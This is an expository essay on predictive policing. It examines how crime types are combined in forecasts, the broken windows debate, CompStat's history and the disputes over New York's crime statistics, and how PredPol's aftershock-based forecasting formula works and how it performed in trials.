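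Nearly every agency combined quite different crimes in a single prediction. MacDonald defended this by saying that several types of crime can be concentrated in the same hotspots. Christopher Herrmann, a criminologist at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, disagreed, telling The Markup that "crime is very specific". The reporters also cited a Philadelphia study that found little overlap between hotspots for different crimes. RAND's guide to predictive policing, which they cited too, recommended against mixing crime types.

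The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because the most common crime in a mixture tends to decide the ranking. Suppose one cell had ten thefts from cars and one robbery last year, while another had three thefts and five robberies. A combined count ranks the first cell higher, by eleven to eight, although the second had five times as many robberies. An analyst could correct for this by giving serious crimes more weight, as HunchLab allowed, or by mapping the two crimes separately. Separate maps would also help patrol officers know what to watch, which might be parked cars in one cell and the door of a bar in another.

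### The case for counting disorder

Many police officers would find it odd to leave out drinking, begging and open drug dealing, since residents complain about them constantly. The usual defence of counting these offences is broken windows theory, which James Q. Wilson and George Kelling put forward in *The Atlantic* in 1982. They argued that a broken window left unrepaired signals that nobody is in charge, so more windows get broken. In the same way, they said, if nobody deals with drunks and rowdy teenagers, law-abiding people become afraid and stay indoors, and more serious offenders move in. Broussard (2023), in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from her book *More than a Glitch*, traces predictive policing to this era of police thinking.

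If the theory is right, disorder today should help predict robbery later, and a program that leaves out disorder loses an early warning. But a correlation between the two would not prove the theory. A street with late bars and few residents may have both drunks and robberies because of the bars. A forecaster could still use that pattern, but arresting the drunks might not reduce the robberies.

Another defence, which doesn't depend on robbery, is that nuisance offences frighten people. An Oakland police officer who joined in the mid-1960s wrote the foreword to a report held by the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. He said the city's police had concentrated on serious crime and given lower priority to loitering, begging, soliciting and public drunkenness in the city centre. He wrote that this behaviour disturbed and frightened people when fear of crime was already contributing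 to economic decline there. Dolan Consulting Group (2025), a consultancy that favours continued enforcement, goes further and maintains that loitering, vagrancy and trespassing raise people's fear of crime more than rates of violent crime do.

Even if that is true, it gives police a reason to care about disorder, but not a reason to include it in a burglary forecast. Fear does real harm, and a shopkeeper who spends every morning moving people out of the doorway has a legitimate complaint. But a program that combines such complaints with burglary reports will predict burglaries less accurately if the two happen in different places.

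The main objection to policing disorder concerns how police use the powers it gives them. *Order Maintenance Policing* describes how keeping public order has increasingly become a way to question, search and detain people on the street. Historically, police used disorderly conduct and vagrancy laws to harass labour organisers and peaceful civil rights protesters, and to drive tramps out of town. An officer has wide discretion to decide whether a man on a corner is loitering or waiting for a friend, so a record of loitering reflects the officer's decision as well as anything the man did.

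Even someone who accepts broken windows theory should hesitate to load arrests for minor offences into predictive software. A City Journal article on measuring public order warns that reports of crimes, arrests and police responses measure it inaccurately and confuse people about what police are trying to achieve. A corner with forty arrests for drinking may be the most disorderly in the city, or a sergeant may have ordered a crackdown there.

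Calls from residents avoid part of this problem, because the police don't choose where the calls come from. A department could map them separately and leave them out of its forecasts of burglary and robbery. The map would show what residents find annoying or frightening, and the department could send a patrol, an outreach worker or someone to fix the lights. But calls aren't neutral either. A resident who reports loitering may be describing a drug market or teenagers with nowhere else to go, and the two can look much the same in the log.

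## CompStat: weekly meetings built on crime maps

CompStat grew out of maps of thefts and robberies on the New York subway. In the 1970s and early 1980s Jack Maple, a transit police officer, covered his office walls with 55 feet of maps and marked each reported crime with a coloured pin. He called them the "Charts of the Future" and used them to decide where officers should wait for the next thief. According to Bedford + Bowery, a local news site, the maps went largely unnoticed until William Bratton took charge of the transit police in 1990 and gave Maple 100 officers to act on them. Robberies and other felonies in the subway reportedly soon fell by about a third.

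In 1994 Bratton became commissioner of the New York Police Department (NYPD) and took Maple with him as a deputy. The department's figures were of little use for this work. Staff compiled them once a quarter, and they were months old by the time they reached precinct commanders, according to West Side Spirit's *The NYPD's CompStat at 25* (2019). Bratton and Maple wanted new figures every week.

Burrington writes in *Policing Is an Information Business* that the first CompStat maps consisted of pins, paper and clear acetate, and that the New York City Police Foundation gave $10,000 towards them because the department had no budget for maps. In WNYC's *Crime By The Dots* (2016), Bratton traces the idea to Boston in the 1970s, where a clerk put dots on large maps every night from that day's crime reports.

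### One weekly cycle

Each precinct sends in its weekly figures, and staff map the crimes and compare the totals with earlier periods. In an example WNYC gives from September 2016, the 44th Precinct in the Bronx had 12 robberies in a week, one more than in the same week a year earlier. Five of them happened on the Wednesday. At the next meeting, a deputy commissioner called out "Forty-four, get ready" to the precinct's commander.

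The commander then has to explain to the department's most senior officers, in front of other commanders, what is happening and what the precinct is doing about it. If the robberies are close to one station, the commander might move a patrol there, and the head of a specialist unit at the meeting might offer detectives. The figures at the next meeting show whether the robberies have continued. John Eterno, a former NYPD captain and one of CompStat's best-known critics, told West Side Spirit that the meetings did get bureaus to share information they had kept to themselves.

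The questioning could be brutal. Burrington writes that name-calling and chair-throwing were regular at the early meetings, which took place twice a week. The screens showed a picture of Pinocchio while one borough commander was speaking.

Maple is said to have written CompStat's four principles on a restaurant napkin:

1. Accurate, timely intelligence.
2. Rapid deployment.
3. Effective tactics.
4. Relentless follow-up and assessment.

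The third is the vaguest because CompStat leaves the choice of tactics to commanders. "CompStat did not provide solutions," Peter Moskos, who studies New York's crime decline at John Jay College, told West Side Spirit. He thinks CompStat was new in asking commanders to account for the crimes in their precincts, which he says the department hadn't done for at least 30 years.

Checking whether a tactic worked is hard because weekly crime counts vary a good deal by chance. If robberies followed a Poisson distribution, a precinct that averaged 12 a week would have 16 or more in about 16% of weeks, or eight weeks a year. If its commander moved officers after each of those weeks, robberies would usually be lower at the next meeting even if the officers had made no difference. Comparing longer periods reduces this problem. The NYPD's CompStat sheet for the 26th Precinct also compares whole years,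 and it shows 3,380 major crimes in the earliest year and 763 in the latest.

### What the meetings predict

CompStat has no forecasting model. Commanders assume that last week's cluster of crimes will continue if the police do nothing, so they send officers there, which Maple called "putting cops on the dots". That assumption is reasonable if a robber keeps returning to one station or the station is dangerous all year, but wrong if the cluster arose by chance or the robber has moved on. A map of one week's crimes can't show which is true.

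Analysts in the Los Angeles trials worked in much the same way. According to Mohler and colleagues, the department followed a CompStat model based on seven-day crime maps, with some street-level intelligence. Each analyst spent an hour and a half to two hours a day searching maps and recent reports for small clusters that might be the start of a hotspot. The researchers called the result "box-on-the-dots".

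An analyst who follows the dots on a crime map has to move the prediction boxes often. In Southwest Division, only 27% of the analyst's boxes were in the same place the next day, and only 3% after 30 days. If most of the risk comes from lasting features of a place, that is a lot of movement.

The analysts did use some judgement. Depending on the division, 30% to 51% of their boxes were in or next to a square that someone using a plain three-day or seven-day count would have picked. Some of the others may have reflected local knowledge, such as where people on parole lived. Some of the chosen squares had no crime during the trial, which led Mohler and colleagues to suspect that choosing twenty squares strained the analysts' memory.

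Ferguson told Bedford + Bowery that after the backlash against predictive policing, some departments were promoting a "return to CompStat" as a more human approach. They were still collecting more data than before, but people would analyze it.

### Whether CompStat reduced crime

Crime in New York fell fast after CompStat began. Murders dropped from 1,951 in 1993 to 983 in 1996, according to Burrington. The NYPD later publicised a fall of almost 80% in major crime since 1990. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) questions that figure.

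Several works give the police, and CompStat in particular, nearly all the credit for New York's fall in crime. Bratton and Maple wrote two of them, and both men later worked as police consultants. George Kelling, who helped develop broken windows theory, co-wrote two more. The criminologist Franklin Zimring's 2011 book is harder to dismiss as the work of an interested party.

The main objection is that the fall began in 1991, three years before CompStat. New York had more than 2,200 murders in 1990. Murders fell by roughly 4% a year from 1990 to 1993, then by 20% a year from 1993 to 1996. Something other than CompStat must have started the decline, but the earlier start doesn't explain why the decline sped up so much after 1993.

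Crime also fell in cities without CompStat. In 1995, CompStat's first full year in New York, Seattle had the largest drop of any city, and its police said they didn't know why. The dates when other departments adopted CompStat are better evidence than one city's results for one year. In a 2011 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, 79% of the 166 departments that replied used CompStat, but just over half said they had begun between 2006 and 2010. CompStat can't have caused the fall in crime in the 1990s in cities that adopted it ten years later.

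The economist Steven Levitt concluded that people had exaggerated the effect of police strategies on crime in New York, and that their effect on national crime was probably minor. Patrick Langan, a former Justice Department statistician, wrote that "scientific proof of CompStat's success is hard to find". Bedford + Bowery lists the main rival explanations for the fall in crime: economic growth, an ageing population, mass incarceration, more executions, larger police forces, wider access to abortion and the end of leaded petrol.

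Most of these changes were national or gradual, so they fit the national decline better than they fit New York's sudden acceleration. More police could help explain both, since New York greatly expanded its force in the 1990s. But the force shrank by thousands of officers after 2000, and recorded crime kept falling. Eterno and colleagues suggest that the smaller force may have lowered the figures, because earlier research found that departments with fewer officers record fewer crimes.

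New York also began cracking down on minor offences at about the time it introduced CompStat, so citywide crime totals can't separate their effects. Nobody has shown how large CompStat's effect was, but it probably helped, since it made commanders concentrate officers where crime was common. Lawrence Sherman, who measured the concentration of calls in Minneapolis, told WNYC that Bratton deserved a lot of credit for this.

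### Downgraded and unrecorded crimes

Police can't easily hide a murder, so the fall in murders must be largely real. Other crimes are easier to reclassify. New York's commanders answer mainly for seven "index" crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. A burglary recorded as trespass and petty theft is not counted among them.

Retired officers have described several ways of doing this. One recalled a robbery recorded as an assault and a larceny, both misdemeanours. Others said that larcenies were recorded as "lost property", or that victims had to go to a police station to report a crime. Some officers searched eBay for a lower price for a stolen item, because theft of cheaper goods is a lesser offence.

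Eterno and Eli Silverman, a professor at John Jay College, surveyed 491 retired officers for a study they released in 2010. Mayor Michael Bloomberg questioned the research and wrongly said that a police union had paid for it. In 2012 the two men and Arvind Verma ran a larger survey. They emailed 4,069 retired officers, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770 of them. The table shows the share who personally knew of a crime report changed to make the figures look better, and the average pressure officers remembered on a scale from 1 to 10.

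| Year of retirement | Knew of a changed report | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crime | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993, before CompStat | 30.3% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Manipulation of crime reports existed before CompStat, and the large increase came after 2002, when Bloomberg was mayor and Ray Kelly was commissioner. Officers remembered more pressure to reduce crime when CompStat began, but also more pressure to report it accurately. That suggests the department's later management was more to blame than the meetings.

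The percentages probably exaggerate the change after 2002. Eterno and colleagues told anyone who had retired since 1994 to answer only about the years from 1994 onwards. An officer who retired in 1996 had about two years to learn of a false report, while one who retired in 2012 could have had 18. This problem affects the pressure scores less, if at all, and they also rose. But the survey can't show how many crimes officers downgraded. "Personal knowledge" could include something a colleague had said, and retired officers with a grievance may have been more willing to reply.

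Eterno and colleagues also cite hospital figures, which are less convincing. Emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, and visits for gun assaults rose from 224 to 514, while the NYPD reported a substantial decline in assaults. But the 1999 figure for gun assaults is far too low, since the NYPD (2026) counted 706 shooting victims in the first eleven months of 2026, the fewest on record. The hospital data must have missed most shooting victims in the early years, and better recording may account for some of the increase.

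The evidence is firmer for particular cases. In 2003 the department admitted that officers on Manhattan's West Side had improperly downgraded 203 crimes the year before. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who wouldn't come to the station. After he complained within the department, officers took him from his home in handcuffs and had him committed to a psychiatric ward for six days. An internal investigation later confirmed his allegations.

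In early 2011 Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its figures. Police said at the time that downgrading happened rarely, if ever, according to NBC New York's *NYPD Forms Crime Tracking Panel*. In its 2013 report, the committee called the auditing "robust" and "professional" but saw room for improvement, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013).

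The report was more critical than those words suggest. Eterno and colleagues quote its finding that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors had reviewed the crime reports. The committee said this could mean careless review or, at worst, complicit supervisors. It recommended regular outside review of the audits and more accountability for the worst errors, and Kelly promised to adopt the recommendations (Morganteen, 2013). The committee examined the auditing system, not the crime reports themselves, so it couldn't determine how common deliberate downgrading was.

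Downgrading can also distort a forecast. A precinct where officers record burglaries as trespass will look safer than it is and may receive fewer patrols.

### The link to stop-and-frisk

Commanders under pressure could also point to their officers' activity. Police stops in New York rose from 97,296 in 2002 to 685,724 in 2011, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union, which counted 88% of the people stopped in 2011 as innocent. Most were Black or Latino. Moskos told West Side Spirit that for five to ten years, when senior officers asked commanders what they were doing about crime, "the answer was 'stops are up'". Stops were easy to count, and commanders could order more of them, whereas they couldn't reduce robberies on demand.

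The captains' union made a similar argument in June 2020, when it asked the city to find another way to manage the police. Its president, Chris Monahan, wrote that CompStat had always been a way of "embarrassing and coercing commanders into more proactive policing". Dermot Shea, by then the commissioner, denied that CompStat directed officers' activity and said it "was never about summonses and arrests for the sake of numbers". The union had its own reasons to blame the system, since its members had carried out the policy and were facing criticism over the George Floyd protests. Moskos, who has no such motive, gives an account that agrees with the union's.

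Bloomberg defended the stops by saying that officers made them where crime was known to happen, in keeping with Maple's "cops on the dots". A cluster of robberies justifies sending officers to a corner, but it gives them little reason to search any particular person there.

CompStat doesn't require mass stops, however. The meetings had been running for eight years by 2002, and they continued after a class action lawsuit led to an independent monitor in 2013 and stops fell sharply. Timothy Malin, who commanded the 20th Precinct, said in 2019 that the meetings had moved from totals of arrests and stops towards detailed reviews of individual cases. The number of stops seems to depend more on what senior officers ask about than on whether they hold the meetings.

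### New York in 2025 and 2026

The NYPD still uses CompStat and publishes its figures weekly. On 3 December 2026, it reported 105,659 major crimes in the first eleven months of the year, down 6.2% from 2025, and a record low of 253 murders. Commissioner Jessica Tisch credited "our data driven precision policing strategy".

The department also judges individual deployments by before-and-after counts. The NYPD (2026) reported in March that youth-related crime had fallen from 252 incidents to 109 in zones where it had deployed officers since September 2025. It counted only crimes committed inside the zones while the officers were on duty, so the figures would miss any crime that moved to another street or a later hour.

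Citywide crime totals are lower when the department first announces them than they are a year later. Vital City's *Why the actual state of crime might be worse than initially trumpeted* (2026) examined 95 monthly totals from 2018 to 2025 and found that the department had later raised every one, by 2.7% on average and by 4.7% under Tisch. The November 2026 total is 7.9% lower than the November 2025 total. If the department raises the new total by 4.7%, the drop will shrink to about 3.5%.

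Vital City, a journal about New York, says these revisions are not evidence of fraud. A misdemeanour assault becomes a felony when an X-ray shows a broken jaw, and a shooting becomes a murder when the victim dies. But the journal says that commanders have an incentive to classify crimes as less serious, and that most of the errors auditors correct are of this kind. In March 2025 the department removed Captain Steven Hyland from a transit district in Queens over allegations that he had told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify complaints. It confirmed that someone had "intentionally misclassified" a "handful" of reports and said these had not significantly affected the district's totals.

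Subway figures have changed the most. Tisch announced that subway crime in the first half of 2025 had fallen to its lowest level since 2010, but the audited figures showed a rise of about 1.5% (Lane, 2026, *Crime is mostly down in NYC, but the NYPD's audited stats often*). The department replied that, excluding the pandemic years, 2025 was still the safest year on the subway since 2009. It also said that hundreds of officials check some 300,000 complaints internally. Eterno praised Tisch's oversight but said the city should hire an outside auditor, as public companies do.

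The choice of comparison year also matters. In mid-2026 Vital City (2026) put major crime about 25% above its 2019 level and felony assault 47.7% above. In September the City Council questioned police officials about how they collect and audit the figures, as ABC7 New York's *NYC Council to question NYPD on how crime data is collected* (2026) had announced that morning. Late corrections are a particular problem for the weekly meetings because commanders have to decide where to send officers when last week's figures are still the least reliable they have.

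## PredPol: a forecast borrowed from earthquake aftershocks

PredPol's formula divides the risk of crime in each grid cell into a steady part, which belongs to the place, and a temporary part, which rises after each new crime and then fades. Its researchers took the idea from seismologists, who separate earthquakes from their aftershocks in much the same way. The formula was meant to help with a problem that crime maps leave unsolved. A commander who sees five robberies near one station in a week can't tell from the map whether they are a temporary spree or the station's usual level of robbery.

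### From simulated burglars to aftershocks

The work began around 2007 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), according to Mackenzie's *Predictive Policing* (2012), an article in the mathematics newspaper SIAM News. The anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham began discussing with the mathematicians Andrea Bertozzi and Lincoln Chayes whether mathematical models could explain criminal behaviour. With Martin Short, then a postdoctoral researcher, they built a simulation in which burglars wandered at random over a grid and chose the targets that looked most attractive. Hotspots formed even though the researchers had not placed any in the simulation. Bertozzi and Short then replaced the individual burglars with two equations, one for the density of offenders and one for the risk of crime. They proved that hotspots form when crimes happen close enough together for their areas of influence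 to overlap.

Neither model could forecast burglary in a real city. The simulation would have required a tracking device on every burglar, and nobody knew the values the equations needed, such as how fast risk spreads. Bertozzi said both models described an idealised society.

George Mohler, who had studied polymers and fluids, then joined the group. Rick Schoenberg, a statistician, told him about stochastic declustering, a method seismologists use to estimate which earthquakes are aftershocks of others. For burglary, the method needs only the times and places of past crimes, which police already have.

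Mohler and his colleagues had some reason to think the method would suit burglary. They took pairs of Los Angeles burglaries less than 200 metres apart and counted the days between them. Very short gaps were by far the most common, as they were for earthquakes in Southern California. If burglaries happened independently at a steady rate, a gap of one day would be about as common as a gap of twenty.

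Burglaries and aftershocks follow similar patterns but have different causes. "One is a physical process, and one is sociological," Mohler told Popular Science in *The Santa Cruz Experiment* (2011). The burglary model also omits the size of the event, which matters a great deal in seismology because large earthquakes produce more aftershocks than small ones. The model treats every burglary alike, whether the burglar took a laptop or emptied the house.

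Zach Friend, a crime analyst for the police in Santa Cruz, California, read about the research in an August 2010 newspaper article and phoned Mohler to offer to try the method. Santa Cruz began using the forecasts in July 2011, four months before the first Los Angeles trial. PredPol's *Event forecasting system* lists a patent application from that September titled "Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) Point Process Crime Forecasting". Mohler and his colleagues began selling the commercial version in 2012, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *To catch a thief*.

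### The 2011 burglary study

The scientific basis for this was the study of 5,376 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley. Mohler and colleagues modelled the rate of burglary at any place and time as a local background rate, which rose and fell with the season across the whole area, plus a contribution from every earlier burglary. They estimated from the data how far this contribution reached and how long it lasted, rather than setting either in advance.

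The 5,376 burglaries produce about 14.5 million probabilities, one for each possible link between two burglaries and one for each burglary having no link. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers repeatedly drew a random sample in which each burglary was either background or triggered by one particular earlier burglary. After 75 rounds, 706 burglaries in the sample, or 13%, counted as triggered, most of them at the same house as the earlier burglary.

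The others mostly happened within 50 to 100 metres, and more often along the street grid than diagonally across it. The extra risk was highest in the first day or two, probably because the same burglar was breaking into several houses. There was a smaller peak at about seven days, which may reflect the weekly routine of the burglar or the victim. After seven to ten days the risk fell to a moderate level and stayed there for several hundred days.

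That long plateau is hard to think of as an aftershock. A burglar may remember a house for a year, but a house with a weak back door may also attract two unconnected burglars in that time. Simulations in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* showed that a model tends to overestimate triggering when it omits lasting risk factors, so 13% may be too high. The true share is probably not zero, because two earlier studies described in the same paper found that simulated burglaries matched real ones much better when each burglary temporarily raised the risk nearby.

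Mohler and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with known answers. Each event triggered 0.2 others on average, and the method's estimates ranged from 0.197 to 0.210. It was less accurate about how long the effect lasted, estimating an average of 11 to 13 days when the true average was 10. These are good results, but the simulated events were generated by the model's own rules, which real burglaries may not follow.

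To test the model's forecasts, the researchers ranked 8,100 cells on each day of 2005, using all the burglaries since the start of 2004. They then counted how many of the next day's burglaries fell in the highest-ranked cells. With 10% of the area flagged, the model's cells contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries, or 25%. Cells flagged by a prospective hotspot map, a density map that gives more weight to recent and nearby burglaries, contained 547, or 21%. A tenth of the cells chosen at random would have contained about 263.

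The earlier comparison used the rival method's original two-month limit. The researchers then gave each method the settings that predicted the most burglaries, including a 39-week limit for the rival. Their own model stayed ahead throughout, but its lead narrowed when they flagged a large area.

Mohler and colleagues attributed their model's advantage to the background rate, which the rival did not estimate. The steady part of the forecast therefore accounts for much of that advantage, although the method was named after the aftershocks and publicized mostly for them. For robbery and car theft, where near repeats matter less, they expected a simple estimate of steady local rates to do better than a map designed for near repeats.

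The 10% figure also needs care because a tenth of the study area is 810 cells covering 32 square kilometres, far more than officers could visit in their spare time. The Los Angeles trials flagged twenty smaller cells per shift.

### The published formula

For the trials, Mohler and colleagues used a simpler version of the model. It gives the rate of crime in a cell at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

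The sum runs over every earlier crime in the cell.

| Symbol | Meaning | Same for every cell? |
|---|---|---|
| λ(t) | Expected number of crimes per day in the cell at time t | No |
| μ | Background rate: expected crimes per day apart from any recent crime there | No |
| tᵢ | Time of an earlier crime, numbered i, in the same cell | No |
| θ | Average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers | Yes |
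| ω | Speed at which the extra risk fades, per day | Yes |

When a crime happens, the cell's rate jumps by θω. This increase then shrinks by the same proportion every day, halving every 0.69/ω days. Over all future time, it adds up to θ expected crimes.

A triggered crime can trigger others. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) gives the expected size of the resulting series, including the first crime, as 1/(1 − θ). If θ is 0.2, each background crime starts a series of 1.25 crimes on average. θ has to be less than 1, because otherwise each crime would trigger at least one more on average and the expected size of the series would be infinite.

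In the 2011 study, the extra risk spread to nearby houses wherever they were, but in the simpler trial formula it stops at the edge of the cell, so a burglary ten metres over the boundary doesn't raise the cell's predicted risk. The formula also has no seasonal term. If burglaries in a student district rise every September, the program can account for the increase only by treating some of the new burglaries as aftershocks of the others.

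### Two cells compared

Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.2 per day, values invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each burglary at first raises the rate in its cell by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per day, and this extra risk halves about every three and a half days.

Cell A has a background rate of 0.040 burglaries per day, or nearly 15 a year, but none recently enough to matter. Cell B is much quieter, with a background rate of 0.010, or fewer than four a year, but someone broke into a house there yesterday. Its rate is

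0.010 + 0.04 × exp(−0.2 × 1) = 0.010 + 0.033 = 0.043

This puts B slightly ahead of A. If nothing else happens in either cell, B's lead will not last.

| Days since the burglary in B | Rate in B | Rate in A | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 | B |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.040 | B |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.040 | A |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.040 | A |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.040 | A |
| 14 | 0.012 | 0.040 | A |

B drops below A about 35 hours after the burglary, so a department with one car to spare should send it to B on the first day and to A from the second day on.

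At cell B's rate of 0.043 burglaries a day, the expected number in a 12-hour shift is 0.021, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.021), or about 2%. The chance in cell A is also about 2%, so the program would be choosing between two cells with almost the same risk, and an officer sent to either one would usually find no burglary.

Real forecasts gave similar numbers. In July 2011, a reporter for Popular Science rode with the deputy police chief of Santa Cruz to a box on Linden Street. The printed sheet listed a 2.06% chance of a crime there that day, with three-to-one odds that any crime would be a home break-in rather than a car crime. Officers had ten such boxes, and if all had the same risk, they could have expected a crime in one of them about every five days.

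### Fitting the model

A police file shows when and where each burglary happened, but not whether an earlier one triggered it. The program estimates this with a standard statistical method called expectation-maximization. It starts with rough values for μ, θ and ω and uses them to estimate which crimes were triggered. It then uses those estimates to improve the values, and repeats the two steps until the values stop changing.

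In the first step, the program takes each crime, j, and divides the responsibility for it between the background and every earlier crime, i, in the same cell:

- Probability that crime i triggered crime j = θω exp(−ω(tⱼ − tᵢ)) / λ(tⱼ)
- Probability that crime j is a background crime = μ / λ(tⱼ)

For each crime, these probabilities add up to one. In the second step, the program treats them as fractions of crimes and calculates new values:

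- θ = the sum of all the triggering probabilities ÷ the number of crimes
- ω = the sum of all the triggering probabilities ÷ the sum of each one multiplied by its gap in days
- μ for a cell = the sum of the background probabilities of its crimes ÷ the number of days of data

The new θ is therefore the share of crimes that the program attributes to earlier ones, and 1/ω is the average delay between a crime and the crimes it triggers. The paper prints the formula for μ with a sum over all cells, which would give one rate for the whole division. This looks like a mistake, since the text describes a separate rate for each cell.

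Suppose cell B had only two burglaries all year, two days apart. With the starting values from the example, the first burglary contributes 0.027 to the rate at the time of the second, and the background contributes 0.010. The program therefore classes the second burglary as 73% triggered and 27% background. No earlier burglary could have triggered the first, so it is all background. The new background rate is (1 + 0.27)/365, or 0.0035 per day, about a third of the starting value. In the next round, with θ and ω unchanged, this lower rate would raise the triggered share of the second burglary to about 89%.

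In cell A, where the background rate is four times as high, the same two-day gap would give a triggered share of only 40% in the first round. This makes sense because two burglaries in two days are more likely to be a coincidence where burglaries are common. A cell with no recorded crime all year gets a background rate of zero, so the formula puts its risk at exactly zero. That estimate isn't credible, but it does little harm when the aim is to find the twenty riskiest cells.

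The company's patent, *Event forecasting system* (2017), gives the number of rounds as about 10 to 50. It also describes two adjustments, one of which ignores any link between crimes in the same cell an hour or less apart, because police could not respond to such a quick series. In tests on past data, this improved the daily forecasts.

The other adjustment deals with repeat crimes at the same address. It sets the probability that such a crime is background to zero, so the program always attributes the crime to an earlier one. This is correct when a burglar comes back a week later, but when unconnected burglars pick a house because of its hidden back door, the attribution is wrong and makes the aftershock effect look larger than it is.

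Missing records have the opposite effect. The program can link a burglary to an earlier one only if both are in the file. If victims report about 40% of burglaries, and reporting one doesn't affect whether the next is reported, the burglary that triggered a recorded one will be missing about 60% of the time, and the program will tend to count the later burglary as background. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) addresses how to fit this class of model to incomplete records, using reporting rates that differ between districts of Bogotá.

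### How large the aftershock effect is

The example depends heavily on the invented value of θ. If ω stays at 0.2 and θ is 0.13, the share found in the San Fernando Valley, a single burglary can never lift cell B above cell A. If θ is 0.5, B stays above A for six days.

In *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, the sociologist Benbouzid describes trying to find out how large the effect is. PredPol kept its source code secret, so he asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose work on aftershocks had inspired the 2011 method, to try his own version of it on public crime data from Chicago.

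Marsan found that earlier crimes explained only 1.7% of later ones in his best model. He doubted such a model could do better than a simple hotspot map. He also found that burglaries in 2015 followed a different pattern from those in 2014, which makes any forecast from past data less reliable.

Mohler replied in September 2015 that his team had found that θ varied widely, between 0 and 0.5, depending on the city and the type of crime. He suggested that Marsan's model, which seemed to have more than 30 parameters, might be fitting chance patterns in the data. But he agreed that a simpler model might sometimes be better. Marsan thought the PredPol researchers had done honest work.

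The two men disagreed less than it might seem. If θ can be zero, the aftershock part contributes nothing in some places, and Chicago may be close to that. A program that refits θ for each city will then rely on the background rate. Its forecast may still be useful, but it will be a map of where crime has been common over the past year, which a department could make without an aftershock model.

### The daily run

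In the Los Angeles trials, the program recalculated μ, θ and ω at 4 a.m. each day before it ranked the cells. At 5 a.m. it set the boxes for the two shifts, which started at 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Foothill Division instead had one set of boxes for the 24 hours starting at 4 p.m.

The researchers chose some of the program's settings for convenience. They set the cell size at 150 metres because that was the size of a city block in Foothill, and used it in the other divisions too. With enough data, smaller cells could follow the pattern of crime more closely, but many small cells would be harder to patrol than a few large ones. Mohler and colleagues call the choice of 365 days of data subjective, though in line with other studies of hotspots.

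Smaller places need crime records that cover more years. The patent recommends on the order of a thousand crimes for an area about ten kilometres across, and Santa Cruz had only 495 burglaries and 160 car thefts in 2010. Mohler's file for the city therefore went back to 2006 and held about 4,300 crimes.

Delays matter more to the aftershock part of the forecast than to the background. In the example, cell B ranked first for only 35 hours, and a victim might take that long to discover a burglary. A burglary dated to the middle of a two-week holiday is a week old when it enters the file, and by then three-quarters of the extra risk has gone.

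The trial formula has no term for the time of day, although officers in Santa Cruz were told the two riskiest hours for each box. The patent describes a separate count of past crimes by hour to identify such times. It also suggests that officers spend fifteen minutes in each box every two hours. On the commercial version's map, according to Benbouzid, a box was red until a patrol car arrived, blue while officers patrolled it and green once they had spent the recommended time there. The change to green did not necessarily mean that the forecast of crime in the box had changed.

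### How little the boxes moved

The boxes in Southwest Division stayed in the same places much longer than one would expect from a forecast of aftershocks.

| Time after a given day | PredPol boxes in the same place | Analyst's boxes in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 27% |
| 30 days | 62% | 3% |

The program kept 97% of its twenty boxes in place from one day to the next, so it replaced about one box every two days. After fifteen days, three-quarters of the boxes were in the same places. The share of the analyst's boxes that matched an earlier map fell quickly, then rose again at about seven days, which suggests that the analyst chose places partly by the day of the week.

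In the worked example, a single burglary put cell B ahead of cell A for less than two days. If many boxes had reached the top twenty this way, the program could not have repeated 97% of the top twenty the next day. Either the background rates decided most of the ranking, or the extra risk faded much more slowly than in the example. The paper does not report the fitted values of θ and ω, so we can't tell which. Either way, the result is close to a list of the places with the most crime over the past year. The trials did not compare the program with a plain 365-day count.

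Mohler and colleagues presented the trials as a test of whether police could disrupt hotspots that change from day to day. The program's boxes could change twice a day but rarely did. If most of the risk of burglary comes from the place itself, the boxes should stay put, and in the trials PredPol's boxes correctly predicted more crime than the analysts' boxes did.

Experienced officers are less likely to learn anything new from boxes that stay in the same places. Friend estimated that about 20% of the flagged blocks in Santa Cruz would have surprised the police, which implies that they would have expected most of them to be high-risk. In North Hollywood, Sergeant Frank Albarran took a reporter for Santa Clara Magazine to a box on Ventura Boulevard, a busy street where thieves often stole from parked cars. "We don't need predictive policing to tell us that," he said. He was also unhappy with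 a box on a quiet residential street, where he could see no reason for the forecast. Officers can't tell from a list of cross streets whether a box reflects fifteen burglaries over a year or one the day before.

### What the formula leaves out

The published formula uses no information about residents' race, income or other characteristics. "We don't put demographics into the model," Mohler told Santa Clara Magazine. But the model's crime reports come from particular neighbourhoods, and its forecast can still send police to some groups of people much more than others.

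The program also has no data on land use, such as where the bars, car parks or empty houses are. It rates the middle of a park as low risk for burglary only because nobody has reported one there. This works for places that stay the same. When a developer finishes a block of flats, the formula gives it no risk until the first burglary, whereas a program that used building records could account for the new homes immediately.

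The formula also leaves out where police have been. If officers catch a burglar after his second break-in, the series ends, but the program still adds the same extra risk to the cell. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that later models include the times and places of patrols.

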